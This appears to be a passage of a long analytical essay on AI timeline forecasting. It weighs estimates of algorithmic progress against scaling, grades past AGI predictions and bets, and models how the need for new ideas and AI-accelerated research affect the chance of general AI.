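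They estimate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about 22,000 times more computing power, while actual computing power grew about a million times. Because the two gains multiply, they can be compared in factors of ten. Better methods supplied about 4.3 of these and computing power supplied 6, so computing power accounted for 58% of the total. A second analysis, which divided up the improvement in performance directly, attributed 60% to 95% of it to scaling. However, the data showed no gain as large as 22,000 times, or even 10,000.

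Later estimates vary much more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with old and new methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares newer models with older ones that needed more computing power to reach the same level. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, makes a similar comparison for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

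| Source | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | none |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI | 16× or 60×, depending on the averaging | 2× to 200× for the following year |

Some of this spread is noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Converting that single comparison into an annual rate would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

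The highest estimates also measure a different kind of progress, which MIRI calls catch-up progress. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the computing power to train, but someone had to train the original first. Catch-up progress is therefore a much better measure of how quickly competitors can match the best models than of how quickly new ideas improve them.

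Even when estimates of algorithmic progress agree, they may not confirm each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that algorithmic progress lowers the price of running models by a factor of 3.22 a year, and treats the similarity between this figure and the training figure as agreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such similar figures have different causes, and that running costs fall mostly because of distillation.

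Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses the true figure is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most had each saved less than half the computing power. The large exception was the transformer itself. It needed 7.9 times less computing power than the leading earlier design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

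Suppose an old design needs 100 units of computing power to reach one level of performance and 10,000 to reach a higher one, while a new design needs 10 and 100. The new design needs 10 times less computing power at the first level and 100 times less at the second, although nobody has improved it in between.

Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain since 2012 at about 3,360 times. Three factors multiply to roughly that figure:

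- the switch from LSTMs to early transformers: 352×
- Chinchilla's finding that developers should use more data and fewer parameters: 3.7×
- everything else they included: 2.6×

The first two account for 88% of the gain, counted in factors of ten. Both pay off mainly at large scale.

The division between ideas and scaling is therefore partly artificial. The extra computing power would have achieved far less without the transformer, which would itself have been a modest improvement at smaller scale. An annual measure of "algorithmic progress" also counts gains from using an old method at larger scale as gains from new methods. The measured rate depends on the baseline too. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of a recent type of transformer appears to grow by 63% a year as budgets increase, but compared with ordinary transformers, it stays at a constant factor of two.

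These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was more than 100,000 times that of any LSTM tested. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, although their method assumed a much simpler relationship with scale. The exact share due to the two changes is uncertain, but the direction is plausible because the advantage was already growing within the range tested.

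Better data also contributed, and it fits neither category well. Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data saved a factor of 12.0 and the newer designs a factor of 3.7. They warn that small models probably benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones do. They also think the main value of design changes was to make huge training runs possible, which their measure doesn't capture.

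Most methodological advances are small. Dario Amodei, quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says that companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much computing power, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10. If their gains multiplied fully, about 13 of the small improvements would equal one of the largest, so a long run of refinements can add as much as a new idea.

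Gundlach and colleagues single out two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla. Only the transformer was a new idea as big as deep learning. Chinchilla corrected how developers split their compute between model size and training data. Neither change added a symbolic component, which is mild evidence against the view that progress depends on one, although nobody has run a comparable study of hybrid systems.

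The same results imply that a design that is only slightly better in a small experiment may be far better in a large one. A university group could therefore have a successor to the transformer and be unable to tell. More computing power helps researchers find such ideas as well as use them.

### Reasoning training as a test case

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. It combined existing techniques, including the transformer, reinforcement learning and written-out intermediate steps, with a new way to train a general language model on long reasoning so that its accuracy kept improving as it wrote more. Developers then scaled up the amount of this training, the number of problems with checkable answers, and the length of the reasoning.

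Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates this improvement in terms of training compute. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg fitted a curve relating the training compute of earlier GPT models to their test scores. They then used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o, o1's probable starting point, would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across models and tests, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

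The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training, but the models used far more computing power per answer. In a comparison of two Claude models, the training and the longer answers contributed about equally, so if the total gain was a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of roughly 3. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement. Most of the others had definite answers, which are the easiest to train on, so the average may overstate the benefit for ordinary work.

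The idea also depended on earlier scaling. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this kind of training began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward at the start. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves one problem in a million will almost certainly have no success to learn from, while a model that solves one in 20 will have about 50.

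Supporters of scaling emphasise the progress made after o1. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of gains to later stages of training and more computing power for reinforcement learning. Amodei counts reinforcement learning as scaling too.

Critics of scaling disagree about how new reasoning systems are. ARC Prize ranks them with the invention of language models, which makes them a new idea. Marcus puts language models "with and without inference time 'reasoning'" in one category and says neither is a direct route to general AI. Advocates of neurosymbolic hybrids could also claim part of the credit for reasoning systems, because exact symbolic checks supplied much of the training signal.

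Reasoning training is best classed as a borderline case, because it is a new method made from known parts and its effect on some tests is comparable to the transformer's. Sceptics who call it a new idea have to accept that one such idea arrived soon after the great scaling efforts began, and that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months. If they call it scaling instead, they have to credit scaling with everything it achieved. Supporters of scaling who call it incremental are stretching the word a long way, and a scaling hypothesis that allows improvements of this size is much easier to defend than one that allows only larger models.

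### Grading predictions

The same three questions apply to every prediction: what the person said would happen, by when, and whether it did.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | No date | Wrong about a general halt; undecided about general AI |
| Marcus, 2024: no massive advance that year | End of 2024 | Doubtful: no GPT-5, but o1 and o3 |
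| Marcus, 2025: no general AI that year | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus: no general AI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years | 2021 | Wrong about the profession |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI "smarter than any one human" | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI, 2026: general AI within a couple of years | About 2028 | Open |

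Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim has no deadline, so only general AI could refute it. The title suggested more broadly that progress was stalling, but models have since gone from failing school mathematics to proving open conjectures.

His argument was stronger when applied only to larger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that these runs no longer brought sufficient returns, and then the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Much of the progress then came from reasoning training. But these setbacks did not establish a permanent limit on pretraining, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI later fixed its pretraining problems.

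Marcus's yearly predictions have done well by his own count. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 nearly correct, with a "possible asterisk" for o3. That exception matters because o3 set its ARC-AGI-1 record in December 2024. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he said that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. By comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts.

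The two records differ in difficulty, because forecasting that general AI will not arrive within 12 months is safe in most years, even for someone who expects it in five years. Marcus's broader remark in the same post, that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns, now looks less accurate. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores came within the following year, although the companies have not disclosed how much of it was due to scaling.

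The optimists' failed predictions are easier to judge. Hinton said in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", but Marcus pointed out in 2022 that no radiologist had lost a job to AI. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a system can do well on test images without being ready for a hospital. Marcus (2025) quoted Musk's April 2024 forecast beside his own list, and Marcus was clearly right on this point.

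Predictions about agents failed in a similar way. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, expected them to set off a "digital labor revolution" in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport found nothing outside programming comparable to Claude Code. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose an option from a menu on a property website.

Almost any predicted date for AGI can be defended if the definition is vague. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said AGI had already been achieved, but by AGI he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building NVIDIA. Anthropic's forecast describes far more capable AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that forecast precise enough to test and judged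 it unlikely to come true. The recent mathematical proofs show that part of the forecast was less far-fetched than it sounded, but they do not meet its full standard, which covers most intellectual work.

### Public bets

Bets force people to settle the terms in advance. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his forecasts. Marcus later agreed on a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, gives the terms.

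Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or a conversation with a non-expert.
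7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. The systems may be adapted to a task but may not be ten entirely separate programs, and the suggested limit per task is about $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide who wins. The loser will donate to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

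The bet is still open. An early Metaculus forecast, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, drew on 54 forecasters and gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that no system had managed more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had managed any.

Task 10 looks much easier now than it did in 2024, because Anthropic's agents have translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for task 4, but its games are small and turn-based, while the task covers "almost any" video game. The Riemann proof may not satisfy task 9, because a mathematician developed it with Claude and the judges would have to count mathematics as science. Brundage can win only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so if the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI must pass every other task, including the Nobel-level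 discovery.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the researchers who later corrected the Chinchilla formula, also thought general AI was further off than many expected. In an earlier bet, they offered even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market question, lists the terms and at one point put their chance of winning at 8%. One milestone was a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, but four others were scores on exams, programming problems and mathematics, so they could lose a bet about general AI because of progress on tests.

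### From benchmark forecasts to AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. *AI 2027*, one of the best-known fast forecasts, erred in the other direction. It describes AI research becoming automated and then accelerating rapidly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded it and found that progress had been slower than it described.

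How much this should change a forecast for general AI depends on the reasons behind the forecast. If an expert expected a late date because mathematics and programming seemed hard for AI, rapid progress in both is a good reason to choose an earlier one. The same progress should matter little to an expert who expected AI to do well soon on tests with exact answers, but doubted that it could learn a job or handle unclear goals. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks where reasoning training helps most.

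A year in which general AI does not arrive is even weaker evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving in a given year and another gives it 1%. If it does not arrive, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. Musk's failed forecast counts heavily against his confidence in 2025, but hardly at all against someone else's forecast of 2030.

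## How the need for a new idea enters a timeline forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods are enough can estimate when general AI will arrive by combining two forecasts. The first extrapolates a trend, on the assumption that current methods are enough. The second assumes that an idea is missing, and adds the time needed to find it to the time needed to build a working system from it.

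### Mixing two forecasts

Let p be the chance that current methods suffice. Then:

P(general AI within t years) = p × T(t) + (1 − p) × I(t)

- T(t) is the chance that the trend reaches general AI within t years, if current methods suffice.
- I(t) is the chance that researchers find the missing idea and develop it within t years, if there is one.

Suppose that, if current methods suffice, general AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The probability that it arrives within t years is then T(t) = t/10. Suppose also that, if a new idea is needed, researchers are equally likely to find it at any time in the next 40 years, and then need five years to develop it. After the fifth year, the probability in this case is I(t) = (t − 5)/40. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods suffice would calculate the probability of general AI within ten years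 as 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 12.5%, or about 56%.

| Chance that current methods suffice (p) | General AI within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 years |
| 80% | 82.5% | 6 years |
| 50% | 56% | 9 years |
| 20% | 30% | 20 years |
| 0% | 12.5% | 25 years |

The ten-year probability falls steadily as p falls, but the median moves unevenly. Lowering p from 80% to 50% adds three years to the median, and lowering it from 50% to 20% adds eleven. This is because the median is the point at which the total probability reaches 50%, and the trend alone can't bring it that far once p drops below about 43%. Two people who put p at 50% and 30% would give medians of nine and sixteen years, which makes their disagreement sound larger than it is. Forecasts are easier to compare when they give the probability for a fixed period.

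Surveys that ask only whether scaling will suffice, such as the AAAI's, are evidence about p but not about I(t).

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from three months to just over four.

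Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach a one-year horizon 28 months after Mythos Preview. If each takes seven months, they would reach it after 49 months. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The forecast also depends on the required success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives Mythos Preview a horizon of only four hours at 80% success. No one knows what horizon general AI requires, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon marks the point where a company could do without human programmers.

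Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark so that, as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how quickly the score rises above 50% as capability increases. Because the scale covers both easy and hard benchmarks, it can still measure progress after models have mastered the older ones. On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has recently grown by about 15 points a year.

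Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months, which matches the recent METR trend. The match is weak confirmation because the rule comes from the models that METR tested. No score on the index corresponds to general AI, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold by judgement.

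Both measures use tasks that a computer can mark. Naam compared them with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths expected from the models' capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster.

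Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that a model's time horizon at 50% success differs by a factor of only two or three between METR's tasks and randomly chosen company tasks. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates a horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. So the same model can have a horizon of minutes, hours or weeks, depending on the work.

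If the gap stays constant at a factor of 33, it delays the forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. A widening gap is more serious, because no fixed delay would correct the forecast. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, while Redwood Research saw no rapid widening. A few months of records from one company are too little evidence to settle whether the gap is widening, but they measure the work forecasters care about more directly than any benchmark does.

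### Ideas that the trends already include

METR's series starts in 2019, so it covers the arrival of models trained to follow instructions, reasoning training and coding agents. It also reflects the use of symbolic tools, since agents that attempt METR's tasks can run commands and programs. Epoch AI found that its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the first widely known reasoning model came out that September. Reasoning training may not explain the whole change, but the faster growth is at least partly due to a new idea.

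T(t) therefore describes a continuation of the recent mixture of more computing power, better data, exact tools and occasional new methods, rather than pure scaling. A forecaster who extrapolates this trend and then adds a delay for another idea as large as reasoning training counts that idea twice. I(t) should cover only ideas that are larger than those already in the trend, or that supply an ability the trend doesn't measure, such as learning a job over several months.

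### Forecasts by the AI Futures Project and Metaculus

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. In August 2026 its researchers added a simpler calculation based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that a company could replace its programmers at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a company could replace its programmers in the spring of 2028.

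Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates forward in November, mainly because of a METR report on research at Anthropic. They forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.
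- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** This system is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is more demanding than general AI as this report uses the term. The forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, so the median of the more bullish among them is no later than 2027.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The researchers published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

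The project's model has no separate branch for a missing idea. A better method adds effective compute, just as buying more chips would, and enough effective compute eventually produces every milestone. The forecasters allow for other possibilities by hand. In the August update by the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland made his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an AI that could replace programmers by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% felt too confident. His adjustment has the same effect as setting p at 86% and giving the other branch no chance before 2030, since 0.86 × 70% is about 60%.

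Metaculus combines many people's judgements instead of using a model. In July 2026, its median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier milestone requires one system to pass a conversation test, reach set scores on language and mathematics tests, and play a particular video game. The later one adds a harder conversation test and assembling a model car from its instructions. It is stricter than most definitions of general AI because it includes robotics, but looser because it doesn't require learning on the job.

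Each Metaculus forecaster can allow for a change of paradigm or ignore it, and readers cannot tell from the site's median how many did each. A median of 2032 could come from people who trust a fairly slow trend or from people who expect a breakthrough soon. Both medians predate METR's November report.

### Alexander's waiting-time argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to estimate I(t) from history. He grants for the sake of argument that language models cannot become general AI, and asks how long the next big idea will take. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects an advance of similar importance in about nine more years. By the same rule, an advance as big as modern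 deep learning, which he dates to 2010, would take about sixteen more years.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Write u for the fraction of the gap that has already passed, with every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a years have passed, the whole gap is a/u years long. The next advance comes within t years if the whole gap is at most a + t, which means that u is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), so:

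P(next advance within t years) = t/(a + t)

For the transformer, this gives a 25% chance (3/12) within three years and a 50% chance (9/18) within nine. For deep learning, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander concludes that someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

But the formula has a long tail, which he mentions only in passing. It gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81.

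The answer also depends heavily on which landmark one chooses:

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| First neural network paper (1943) | 83 years | 28 years | 83 years | 249 years |

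Marcus and LeCun both think the field took a wrong turn with language models, so Alexander chose landmarks that suit his opponents. The last row fits the view that neural networks were the mistake. The assumption that we are at a random moment in the gap is also doubtful. People argue about the next paradigm now because the current one is booming, and if booms come early in the gap, the remaining wait is longer than the formula implies. The wait could also be shorter, because few people recognised the transformer's importance in 2017 and its successor may already exist.

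A larger weakness is that the formula estimates when the next advance of a certain size will come, regardless of what that advance does. It may not supply what general AI lacks. For example, it could make language models ten times cheaper to train without making them better at learning on the job.

### Several ideas, old ideas and the time to use them

General AI may need more than one idea. Demis Hassabis suspects one or two, and Marcus's programme has four parts. Suppose it needs two, that each takes as long to find as the formula gives for the transformer, and that researchers can begin looking for the second only when they have the first. If the two waits are independent, the chance of having both is:

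P(both within t years) = t/(2a + t) − 2a²/(2a + t)² × ln(1 + t/a)

With a = 9, needing two ideas, one after the other, instead of one lowers the chance of success within three years from 25% to 4%, and within nine years from 50% to 18%. The median rises from nine years to 28. If researchers can look for both ideas at once, the chance is 6% within three years and 25% within nine, and the median is about 22 years. The number of missing ideas, which nobody knows, therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation.

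Alexander counts from the last success, but one could also count from the first failed attempt. Towell and Shavlik built a hybrid from logical rules in 1994, so if hybrids are the missing idea, researchers have been trying for 32 years. The formula then gives a 25% chance of success within the next 11 years and a 50% chance within 32, which is much less encouraging than nine years.

However, the time an idea has gone without success can be a poor guide to its prospects if the obstacle was hardware. In 2011 backpropagation had been popular for about 25 years without making neural networks the leading method. The formula would have given a 4% chance that this would change within a year, and in 2012 it did, once Hinton's group had large enough data sets and fast graphics processors. Hybrids from the 1990s also lacked today's language models, which can turn ordinary text into symbols, so their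 long record of disappointment is weaker evidence than the number of years suggests.

The remaining part of I(t) is the time between discovery and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a new paradigm could use existing data centres. Reasoning training supports his argument, because DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But reasoning training started from existing language models, whereas a design that learns from video or from its own actions might need new data, new software and perhaps different chips.

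Putting Alexander's wait into the mixture shows how much the choice matters. The trend branch and the five years of development are the same as before, and only the wait for the idea changes:

| p | Within ten years, idea equally likely over 40 years | Median | Within ten years, Alexander's wait | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.5% | 6 years | 87% | 6 years |
| 50% | 56% | 9 years | 68% | 8 years |
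| 20% | 30% | 20 years | 49% | 10 years |
| 0% | 12.5% | 25 years | 36% | 14 years |

The wait for a new idea moves the median forecast by a decade or more for someone who doubts current methods, but hardly changes it for someone who trusts them. People who debate only p would miss this difference.

Alexander also argues, independently of the formula, that the leading companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he says, they would try the proposals already in circulation, and scaling would resume after a few months of confusion. The shift to reasoning training in 2024, when larger pretraining runs were disappointing, looks like an example. But it is only one example, and the argument depends on a suitable proposal already existing. The companies would also have to notice the stall, and they might continue with the same methods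 for years if models kept improving on benchmarks but still could not learn a job.

### A new paradigm that advances abruptly

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that general AI needs a different paradigm but draws an alarming conclusion from this. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he argues that language models will not scale to general AI. He expects a system that learns continually from its own experience, more as the brain does. He doubts that training a model to imitate people can produce such a learner, because a model can copy what an expert does today without acquiring the ability to learn that will change what she does next year.

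Byrnes expects the new paradigm to need far less data and computing power than language models, because the brain needs far less. Existing data centres would have much more capacity than it requires. A small group might work on it for years with unimpressive results, find the last missing part, and have a superhuman system soon afterwards. In the mixture, this means a low p, an uncertain wait and almost no time for development. With Alexander's wait, reducing the development time to zero raises the chance within ten years from 36% to 53%.

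Forecasters would therefore get no warning from trends. The capabilities index could level off, and they could move their forecasts to later years just as the new method was about to work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with scale, which makes part of this plausible.

The evidence for an abrupt final step is weaker. Language models went through several clumsy generations before they became useful. The brain's efficiency shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how many parts of the method are missing or whether the last one will make a sudden difference. Byrnes's view is a good reason to distrust a forecast that assumes a long delay if general AI needs a new idea, but it does not provide a date.

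### The case that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. Bouchard's central claim is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, much as Chollet defines it. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practised for 23 years, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much experience.

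Bouchard gives five reasons why scaling will not close this gap:

1. The electricity is not available. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that increasing reinforcement learning by as large a factor again would take five times the world's current annual generation.
2. Models cannot learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text.
3. Many skills have almost no recorded examples. Psychotherapy sessions, for instance, are private.
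4. Most jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt from very little new data.
5. Models do not generalise, and in Bouchard's judgement had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

The fifth reason no longer holds. AI systems have since proved open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra also learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person, although it had vast earlier training. Ord's calculation is a serious objection to repeating the same training on a larger scale, but it assumes that the methods do not become more efficient. Missing data and changing jobs remain the strongest reasons, because no result in mathematics or on puzzles shows that a model can become a competent therapist or adapt to a reorganised office.

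Even someone who accepts all five reasons has reason to doubt a forecast below 0.1%. In the example at the start of this section, the trend has a 70% chance of reaching general AI within seven years if current methods suffice. For the total to stay below 0.1%, p would have to be below about one in 700, even if a new idea had no chance of arriving in time. Bouchard writes that a new idea could come soon or take more than a century. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that general AI won't arrive by 2032. A forecast of 5% or 10% would keep most of the argument and be much easier to defend.

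### AI systems that search for the missing idea

The mixture forecast treats the scaling trend and the wait for a new idea as independent. AI that does research would link the two, because better language models could shorten the search for their replacement.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, growth was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was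 confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues reach. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

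There are several reasons for caution:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main conclusions.
- The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.
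- It relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting acceleration.
- Other inputs grew too. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.
- Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

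Employees reported in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait a week for a training run.

These findings matter most for T(t). How far they apply to I(t) depends on whether AI speeds up the search for new paradigms as well as the improvement of existing ones. If AI doubled the speed of both discovery and development, everything in the idea branch would take half as long. With Alexander's wait and p at 20%, the chance of general AI within ten years would rise from 49% to 70%, and the median would fall from ten years to a little over six.

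AI is likely to have a smaller effect if it helps with only part of the work. Suppose people would take nine years to find an idea, spending six on coding and experiments and three on deciding what is worth trying. If AI made the coding and experiments four times as fast but didn't speed up the decisions, the search would take 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 years. No matter how fast the coding and experiments became, the search would still take at least three years.

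AI may be getting better at those decisions too. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at judging which research to pursue, on questions with checkable answers. The mathematical proofs are further evidence that models can find ideas experts missed. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the model's Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

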